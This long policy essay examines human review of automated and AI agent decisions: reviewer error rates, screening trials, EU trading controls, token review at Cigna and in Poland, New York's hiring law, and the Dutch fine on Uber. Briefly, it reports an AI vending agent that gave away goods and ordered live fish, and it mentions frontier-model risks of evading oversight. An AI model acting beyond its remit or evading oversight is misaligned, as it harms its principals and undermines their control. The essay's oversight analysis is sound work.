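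If reviewers perform this poorly, a law that requires them may make decisions worse. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), the American legal scholar Orly Lobel criticises lawmakers for comparing software with perfection instead of with the people it would replace. She proposes a right to automated decision-making to complement the right to a human one. In the earlier article where he found the right to a human decision poorly defined, Huq also suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

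Suppose a machine gets a share e of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and mistakenly changes a share f of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review improves the results only when c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

Human review can add more mistakes than it removes when the machine is accurate. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the wrong outputs and mistakenly changes 2 percent of the right ones. If the machine makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 files, she corrects 50 and adds 18. If a better machine makes only ten, she corrects five and adds about 20. She is as good at her job as before, but her employer is now paying for review that increases the number of mistakes.

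The experiments give very different values for c and f. The knee clinicians ended with the right diagnosis in 67 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, and with a wrong one in less than 1 percent of the cases it got right. Review by clinicians this accurate would improve results as long as the AI's error rate was above about 1 percent. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they stopped about 60 percent of the unrequested ones but also refused about 6 percent of those the task required. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, requiring approval at those rates helps only when more than about 9 percent of the proposed actions are unrequested. If allowing an unrequested action, such as reading someone's private messages, is ten times as bad as refusing a required one, such as adding a calendar entry, the threshold falls to about 1 percent.

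Machines already do much better than people at some tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American physicians access to a language model while they diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

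This supports Lobel less directly than it seems, because the physicians were not reviewing the model's diagnoses. They could consult it as they would a textbook, and they may have asked it poor questions. Someone had also already examined the patients and selected the facts for the written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found GPT-4 modestly helped physicians with patient care tasks. Still, if a model diagnoses better than a doctor given the same facts, a rule that lets the doctor overrule it needs a justification other than accuracy.

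Compulsory review also delays decisions and takes experts away from other work, as in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or a procedure in which software first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

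The new procedure required 44 percent fewer readings. Radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women screened with it, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and the share of false alarms was nearly the same. In January 2026 the researchers also reported the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are the best evidence of what the readings had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women under the new procedure and 1.76 under the standard one, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers could therefore conclude that removing a reader had not made screening less safe.

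MASAI is the best evidence that a rule requiring a fixed amount of human work can hold back an improvement. If Swedish law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, the researchers would have needed an exemption to run the trial, and clinics would need a change in the law to apply the result. But a rule requiring only one human reader would not have blocked the trial, because a radiologist still read every image. The trial doesn't show whether the software could have dismissed the low-risk images alone, and it tested one product in one region, with radiologists who were used to reading without it.

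### What reviewers do besides catching errors

Defenders of review can answer that people need a way to contest a decision, and that appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and that 10 percent of those 100 appeal, compared with 1 percent of the others. The lender then receives about 109 appeals, ten of them justified. The reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects half the wrong outputs and mistakenly changes 2 percent of the right ones, would correct five refusals and wrongly reverse about two. If she reviewed all 10,000, she would correct 50 but wrongly reverse about 200.

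Applicants who appeal can also submit a new payslip or correct an entry, so the reviewer would probably do better than this. But 90 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, so her skill doesn't help them. A right to request review therefore makes the best use of a mediocre reviewer, while a ban on deciding without a human covers every applicant but needs a good reviewer.

Accountability is another reason to keep a human reviewer. An applicant can question an officer, and a lawyer can question her under oath, as one in Maine did with a man who signed foreclosure affidavits. But it is unfair to blame a reviewer for a mistake she couldn't have noticed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared such people to the crumple zone of a car, because they absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology. Accountability justifies a reviewer only if she has the information and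 authority to change the result. Otherwise, it would be fairer to hold the company responsible for its software.

Defenders of human review also point to rare but severe failures. Officers make different mistakes from one another, but a faulty update can make software refuse every applicant from one town in an afternoon. Average accuracy hides this risk, since a system can be right 99 percent of the time and still fail on a whole group. A person who understands the work may notice that a result is absurd even though no rule forbids it.

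The experiments only partly support this argument. The programmers readily dealt with failures that set off an alarm, but missed most of those that didn't. Someone who sees only her own 24 files might also not notice that the approvals no longer include the town. The kind of overseer the AI Act requires could watch the totals and would be more likely to notice, provided she knew enough about lending to recognise an unusual total.

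### Better review

Firms can improve c and f by changing how reviewers work, most obviously by having the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer, which prevents anchoring. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, so judging first didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. An officer who judges first also has to read the whole file, so the lender saves little of her time.

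Another option is to slow reviewers down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by delaying the suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chooses software by asking its staff may well reject the most effective designs.

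Warnings about which outputs to doubt can also help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in which 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the physicians were partly relying on those models to catch ChatGPT's errors, which works only as long as the models don't all make the same mistake.

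A firm can go further and withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a range of uncertain AI results for which the advice did more harm than good. They estimated from existing data that hiding those results would have reduced automation bias by 42 percent, but they did not rerun the experiment. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) pursued the same idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using a second model to select which predictions to withhold, partly because predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients. Clinicians would have to judge the hardest cases without AI advice, so they would need to keep their skills.

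*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. It also proposes limiting how many reviews each person does, and adding reviewers or pausing less important agents when requests pile up. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise their own fatigue. These measures follow from what researchers know about attention, but neither work tests them, and all raise the cost of review.

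The framework's most useful proposal is to plant known errors among the files and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. A lender could add 20 refusals a month to an officer's usual 500, each containing an obvious mistake such as a default that belongs to someone with a similar name. If she catches 14, the lender has a rough estimate of c, the share of wrong refusals she catches, which her override rate alone cannot provide. She would probably watch more closely for errors during the test, because wrong files would make up almost 5 percent of the total instead of 1 percent. She might also become too suspicious of correct refusals, so the lender would have to measure f, the share of correct refusals she reverses, for example by having a second officer check a sample of her reversals without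 knowing who made them.

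## Decisions that no review duty reaches

A lender can test its reviewers with planted errors because it employs people to read refusals. But no law requires a person to review most of what a company's software does on the company's own behalf. Laws that require human review nearly always protect the person a decision affects, such as an applicant, a courier or a patient. They rarely require a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, to check what its own system has done. Lawmakers mostly leave that to the principal's self-interest.

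*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost more than 1,000 dollars at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. A human reviewer would have stopped the fish order, but no law required one, and the loss fell on the people who had chosen not to have the orders reviewed.

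A race to full autonomy matters more when others bear the losses, or when many firms hand over the same decisions at once. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast is mainly about decisions on investments, suppliers and resources, which seldom concern an individual whom a review duty protects.

### Five agents

| What the agent does | Main rules in the EU | Must a person review each decision? |
|---|---|---|
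| Negotiates a supply contract between two firms | Contract law | No |
| Buys for a consumer | Consumer and payment law | No, but the consumer must usually confirm the payment |
| Changes a company's software | Product security law, if the software is part of a product | No |
| Trades securities | MiFID II and its technical standard | No, but a person must approve the software and its material changes |
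| Ranks job applicants | GDPR Article 22 and the AI Act | Yes, unless an exception applies |

Supply contracts are the clearest gap. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and none of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas covers purchases between companies. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

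Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on contracts made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading firm, B2C2, sell ether through its software at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what the programmer had in mind when he wrote B2C2's software. That test will be harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose its prices.

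Consumers have more protection, though it doesn't come from a reviewer. EU law lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can review their agents' choices afterwards. Hotel bookings and flights are exceptions, and travel is a standard example of what agents can do. techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* lists booking travel first among the tasks that agents can complete with minimal oversight.

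EU payment rules come closest to requiring review by the principal. A bank must usually have its customer confirm an online payment with two proofs of identity, such as her phone and her fingerprint, and the confirmation is valid only for that amount and payee. Lawmakers designed the rule to prevent fraud, but it also makes her look at what an agent is about to spend. The rule has exceptions for small sums and for payees she has marked as trusted. She may also confirm without thinking, as many of Yan's participants did when they approved actions they had not requested.

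An agent that changes software faces fewer obstacles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps common kinds of agent to the rules they trigger. For an agent that writes, tests and deploys code, it lists the AI Act's transparency duties and, if the code goes into digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of those products. Neither requires a person to approve a change. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon made senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes. If so, that was Amazon's own choice, and it could drop the requirement at any time.

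The gap is most serious at companies whose agents help write the software for the next generation of AI. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models assess the risk of losing control of them, including a model's ability to evade oversight. But Gardhouse and colleagues find almost nothing in the code on oversight procedures or emergency stops for agents. A developer could follow it and still let agents make every change to its training software.

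Only the ranking of job applicants triggers a duty to review individual decisions, and employers may not know they have it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO found that many employers that automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

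### How the law controls trading software

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has applied since January 2018. Its Article 17 covers algorithmic trading, in which software sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. Firms must have effective systems and risk controls and tell regulators that they trade this way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the technical standard that sets out the details, never requires a person to approve an ordinary order.

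Before trading starts, the firm tests the software away from live markets, and a person designated by senior management authorises its use. The firm also sets limits on the price, value and number of orders, the number of securities, the size of its positions and the number of markets. While the software trades, controls block any order outside these limits, and a counter disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee switches it back on.

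If a firm caps orders at 500,000 euros and a misplaced decimal point produces an order for 5 million, the firm's controls stop it before it reaches the market. If the firm does want to buy that much, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm therefore pays for human review only of orders that exceed the cap.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team also monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once ("kill functionality" in the standard). Every year it tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and senior management approves a report on the results.

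The standard does strictly require review, but of changes to the software. A designated person must review every material change before it goes live, with a review proportionate to the size of the change, and the firm must record who made and who approved it. A bank's trading software therefore has a protection that its other software may lack.

The testing rules exempt software that only suggests trades for people to carry out by hand. Lawmakers thus accepted human approval as a substitute for testing. The exemption is generous, because reviewers often accept a machine's suggestion.

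### Why lawmakers chose limits over approval

A trading firm may send a million orders in an eight-and-a-half-hour day. If a trader took 30 seconds to check each one, the firm would need about 980 traders working without a break. The delay would also make the decisions worse, because a price that was right when the software chose it may be wrong half a minute later, whereas a refused loan application can wait a few days for review with little harm.

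Lawmakers were also regulating an existing industry. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) begins by noting that market participants already used trading technology extensively. Requiring a person to approve each order would have abolished much of that business.

They were worried about disorder in the market, which a person looking at single orders might not see. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server then sent many unintended orders. Within about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than 460 million dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had checked the installation, and that Knight's systems had emailed staff 97 messages about an error before the market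 opened. No reviewer could have kept up with the orders, but a colleague with a checklist could have found the missed server in a few minutes. The EU's later duty to review changes requires a person to check at that stage.

The same approach suits other fast decisions if software can measure the harm when it acts. Nobody can review each of Uber's ride allocations, but a legislator could set a minimum hourly pay that the software may not undercut. A purchasing agent can work under limits on price and quantity, but those limits would not catch a clause that makes the buyer liable for the supplier's delays. Such limits are nearly useless for decisions about job applicants, because no number available at the time shows whether a rejection is wrong.

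Stopping the system has limits too. The kill functionality cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted, so it would not have undone Knight's completed trades. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state that can be restored. Engineers can restore code from a backup, but they cannot recall customer data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

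### What regulators and scholars say about agents

Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act mentions AI agents. Regulators have mostly answered that the existing rules apply. In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agents that set out four possible futures for the next two to five years and announced updated guidance on automated decisions. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026) summarises the ICO's position that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and must follow the rules on automated decisions when the effects are legal or significant. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) advises firms to map where their agents might make such decisions, and notes that the ICO report is not formal guidance.

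It is harder to identify the decision when an agent is involved than with a credit score, because an agent takes many steps and any of them may settle the outcome. An agent that searches for job candidates, contacts some of them and books interviews never formally rejects anyone. After SCHUFA, a court could still treat an early step such as the search as the decision if the employer relies strongly on its result.

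In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission similarly takes the view that agents are not a separate category, but that the Act's definitions are broad enough to include them. It calls its views "only preliminary". Which duties apply depends on the agent's purpose. Nannini and colleagues observe that the same technology triggers the full high-risk rules when it screens CVs, but only transparency duties when it summarises meetings.

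General-purpose agents fit this scheme badly, because their makers sell them for almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An employer that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose its maker excluded becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

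*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests the safety of agents over several steps, uses this example of an employee who has an agent sort job applications. It concludes that somebody must then be a high-risk provider. It also suggests that the draft guidelines could make every general-purpose model high-risk. That suggestion goes too far, because the Act applies the high-risk category to systems with a purpose and regulates models separately. The example is still worrying for a small firm, because one employee's shortcut could oblige it to build human oversight into a product it did not make and may not be able to inspect.

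Scholars also doubt that the AI Act's oversight rules would work for the agents they do cover. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. They also read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures but not clearly requiring deployers to carry out the complex ones. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that public bodies rely on occasional approvals within one department, while an agent may work continuously across several. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace.

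*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that setting constraints beforehand can count towards effective oversight under Article 14. Baum and Laux also expect this approach to remain workable for fast agents, and the trading standard is a working example. It is less clear who must set the constraints, because Article 14 binds the provider, while the deployer appoints the overseers. A firm that buys a purchasing agent knows its own budget, but only the provider can build in a limit that the agent cannot exceed.

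### Directors who delegate to AI

Company law regulates how a company makes decisions for itself, but it does not fill the gap. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be a natural person. Germany requires the same of management board members, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. The board may delegate most other decisions, and company law does not generally require the delegate to be human.

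Directors owe the company a duty of care in how they decide and supervise. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. A board that approved a merger on an AI agent's recommendation without studying the deal would take a similar risk. Delaware changed its law the following year to let companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and many have done so.

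Directors must also make a good-faith effort to have a system that tells them about the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after its products caused a fatal listeria outbreak. He had plausibly alleged that the board had no procedure for overseeing food safety. By analogy, a retailer that leaves all its purchasing to AI agents should report to its board on what they buy, what they lose and how often a person intervenes. A board could meet the duty this way without anyone reviewing a single purchase. Both cases concerned companies run by people, so it is uncertain how they apply to AI agents.

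Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects these duties to lose importance as automation advances. Companies give managers discretion because nobody can write rules for every change in circumstances. Where software can calculate the best decision, owners need to give managers less discretion, and managers become more like trustees looking after property than directors making business judgements. Fagan acknowledges that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion. He also cites legal scholar Katja Langenbucher's proposal that courts apply different levels of scrutiny to boards' use of AI.

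Even strict scrutiny of directors would not set a minimum level of human review for all companies. Directors owe their duties to the company, and shareholders usually enforce them. Shareholders who profit because a company has dropped its human reviewers have no reason to sue, and those who prefer slower, human decisions have no claim if the company does well.

### Review by principals, or limits, liability and shutdown

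One response to these gaps is to require principals to review what their agents do. If a manufacturer's agent made 2,000 supply contracts a month, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. If the law required human review only for contracts above 50,000 euros, and there were 40 of these, one person could spend an hour on each and finish in 40 hours. The rule would also have to count related purchases together, or the agent could avoid review by splitting a 120,000-euro order into three.

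In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation a task needs would depend on its risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Nannini and colleagues suggest deciding on oversight action by action, so the same kind of decision might need a person on one day and not on another. Their approach would direct human attention well, but a fixed list is easier to enforce because an inspector would not have to work out how risky an action looked at the time.

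The main argument against a general review duty on principals is that they already have a reason to review. A manufacturer that signs a bad contract bears the loss, as Ford did with its defective cars, so the law would mainly add reviews that cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Enforcement would also be unusually weak. When a firm fails to review its own purchases, nobody outside the firm knows or has lost anything, so the firm could do token reviews at almost no legal risk.

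The other response is to give up review of individual acts and rely on limits, liability and shutdown. Limits are much easier to inspect than human review, since a regulator can have a firm submit an oversized test order and see whether the controls block it. But trading firms set most of their own limits, based on their capital, strategy and appetite for risk. A firm may loosen its limits if its rivals allow their software more freedom, just as it might have dismissed its reviewers. To stop that, regulators would have to set some of the limits themselves.

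Liability gives a firm a reason to choose sensible limits if victims can trace the harm. Trading firms must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind every order. For AI agents in general, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the cause of an accident may lie in the model, the tools connected to it or the settings, each controlled by a different company. Liability also does little to deter a firm that could cause more damage than its assets are worth.

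Shutdown is useful only if the firm can manage without the system. The trading standard requires firms to plan how they will handle outstanding orders and positions once the software is off, and to test the plan every year. A manufacturer that had dismissed all its purchasing staff would hesitate to stop a faulty automated purchasing agent, because no one else could order steel. Lawmakers who rely on shutdown should therefore require firms to keep enough competent staff to take over, which is a smaller duty and easier to defend than having them read every contract.

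The trading model is the better guide for preventing accidents. It concentrates human judgement on starting the system, changing it, allowing exceptions and restarting it after a stop, all of which happen slowly enough for a person to consider. Applying it to agents that change software would be a large improvement, though the benefit would shrink if firms updated their agents every hour and reviewers had to approve the updates at that pace.

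The trading model would not prevent full autonomy. A company could set careful limits, test its stop button every year and still leave every purchase to software. If lawmakers want people to keep making some economic decisions, and not only to contain the damage when software makes them, they have to name those decisions in law and reserve them for people. Selling the company, closing a plant and raising an agent's limits would be reasonable candidates, because they are rare, hard to reverse and important enough to justify a week of somebody's time.

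## How firms avoid human review, and what enforcement costs them

Even where the law reserves a decision for people, a firm can avoid paying for genuine human review. It can claim that its software only assists the person who decides, and that the review requirement therefore does not apply. Or it can accept the requirement and use token reviewers. Both are much cheaper than genuine review. The claim that software only assists is also hard to punish, because managers may sincerely believe it.

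### Software that "only assists"

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law does not require human review, but an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it. An employer has none of these duties if its software leaves enough of the decision to people, so the law raises much the same question as the word "solely" in the GDPR.

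The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions people reached in other ways.

Under these rules, an employer must comply if it gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and work experience 30 percent each, but not if it weights all three equally. Even with equal weights, the score can still decide who gets the job if nearly all applicants receive similar marks for their interviews and experience. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software and do not have to report their conclusion to anyone.

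In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell from outside which of the other employers had broken the law, because some may use no such software and others may have decided that theirs only assists human decision-makers.

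The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. The post adds that the department received two complaints in two years. The city correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

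The department would probably have received few complaints even if violations were common. Applicants normally learn from the employer's notice that software will score them, but an employer that has wrongly decided that its software only assists sends no notice. Many people also don't know their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

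From January 2027, rules from California's privacy regulator require businesses to notify people before using technology to make significant decisions about them without human involvement, for example in hiring or lending. In many cases people may also opt out. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

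A New York employer can avoid Local Law 144 at no cost by giving a score less weight. A Californian employer can avoid the state's rules only by paying for a competent reviewer, so an employer that avoids them honestly still provides human review. An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. The rules therefore don't cover an employer whose recruiter reads every file carefully but almost always follows the score.

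Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has taken a similar approach to a company that planned to have AI analyse, score and rank CVs. The company called the AI a support tool because a person would make every final decision. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the AEPD issued a formal warning that the person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. The AEPD can issue a warning, which is not a penalty, without being certain that a company will break the law, so it could act before the software had rejected anyone.

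In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures people without specifying what the human does. They point out that the law can reward such vague claims. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so firms had a reason to claim one. The paper doesn't measure how often firms make such claims without justification. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the answer, which are good questions for inspectors too.

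### Token review in Poland and at Cigna

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based largely on their answers to a questionnaire. The profile determined what help a job centre could offer, and people in the third profile could receive very little. The software was supposed to advise the clerks, who could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

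Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks lacked the time to consider each case, feared trouble with their supervisors if they disagreed with the software, and assumed it was objective. All three would discourage clerks from changing a profile they thought was wrong. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute should have specified what data the system could use, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

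The American health insurer Cigna used a system that compared each diagnosis with the test or treatment the patient's doctor had billed for. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the system passed the claim to one of the company's doctors to refuse. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the company's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

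Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, or two months' work for about 45 doctors. If a doctor costs 150 dollars an hour, the longer reviews would have cost 2.25 million dollars instead of 15,000 dollars. Many of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, and according to an estimate in an internal document, only 5 percent of patients would appeal, so most refusals would never reach anyone who read the file.

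Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system matched codes with simple technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. This is a fair answer to the claim that software withheld treatment, but patients could still be billed for care they had expected their insurance to cover. If state law or the insurance contract required a doctor to judge the claim, it does not matter whether the system used AI.

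Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. He found it plausible that Cigna had violated the terms of its insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. At that stage he only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked.

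### What an override rate can hide

A low override rate alone doesn't prove token review. If software makes one mistake in a hundred files, a perfect reviewer will override it one time in a hundred. The Polish clerks' rate is suspicious because of what they said about their work.

Two lenders with the same reversal rate can have very different results. In one example, each lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, and its reviewers reverse 90 of those refusals, or 0.9 percent.

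| | Careful lender | Careless lender |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers reverse | 90 | 80 |
| Correct refusals that reviewers reverse | 0 | 10 |
| Mistakes that remain | 10 | 930 |

An inspector who saw only the override rates could not tell the lenders apart. She would also need to know how often the software was wrong, which the lenders may not know themselves.

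Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse. A lender could meet a 3 percent minimum by telling its reviewers to reverse every 33rd refusal without reading it, and a lender whose software made few mistakes would have to approve people who could not repay.

### Better evidence of token review

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect. An adult reads about four words a second, so a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a medical file can read about five words of it. An inspector can often detect reviews this fast without opening a file, by dividing the reviewers' paid hours by the number of decisions they signed.

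Averages can mislead, however. A doctor who spent two minutes on one file in a hundred and no time on the rest would also average 1.2 seconds. The inspector therefore needs to know how long the reviewer spent on each file and what the reviewer opened. Short times expose the crudest token reviews, but long times don't prove that a review was careful, since a firm can keep the approval button inactive for five minutes while the reviewer answers her emails.

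A regulator could also require firms to test their reviewers with planted errors, and a small test would identify reviewers who don't read the files. If the test includes 20 obviously wrong refusals, a reviewer who catches half of such errors on average has less than a 1 percent chance of catching four or fewer. A reviewer who reverses one file in a hundred at random will almost never catch more than two. With only five planted errors, the first reviewer would miss all of them about 3 percent of the time.

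The firm must not tell its reviewers which files are tests, and someone must remove the tests afterwards so that nobody receives a false decision. A regulator that doesn't trust the firm to do this could send in fictional applicants, as American fair housing groups send people to enquire about flats. Fictional applications are harder to use when a lender checks identities and credit records, but they are practical for jobs.

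Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the score, as well as when they disagree, would stop agreement from being the easier choice and leave a record. The reason should refer to something in the file that the score did not already contain, such as "her payslip confirms the income on the form", and not just say "I agree with the assessment".

A language model could write 400 plausible reasons a day, so written reasons alone are weak evidence that a person reviewed the decisions. An inspector can also check whether a stated fact appears in the file and whether the reviewer opened the document that contains it. She can interview the reviewer about a decision from the previous week. In Maine, a lawyer exposed robo-signing by questioning one employee. An employee who faces a personal penalty for lying has more reason than her employer to tell the truth.

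To fake all of this evidence, a firm would have to invent reading times, plant false reasons and coach its staff, which may cost almost as much as reviewing properly. In the worked example, the cost of faking records was enough by itself to make genuine review more profitable.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The organisation added to the complaint in 2021. The CNIL passed the case to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and the AP began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

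The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, and that Uber had since stopped both violations.

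The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber over decisions that, in its view, no person had made. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". This is easier to prove than a case in which the firm has human reviewers, such as the one in 2023 where Amsterdam appeal judges had to decide whether Uber's review team made any difference. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the AP added that a human review would have had to be capable of changing the outcome.

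Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda* also quotes Uber's objection that the investigation concerned policies it abandoned years ago.

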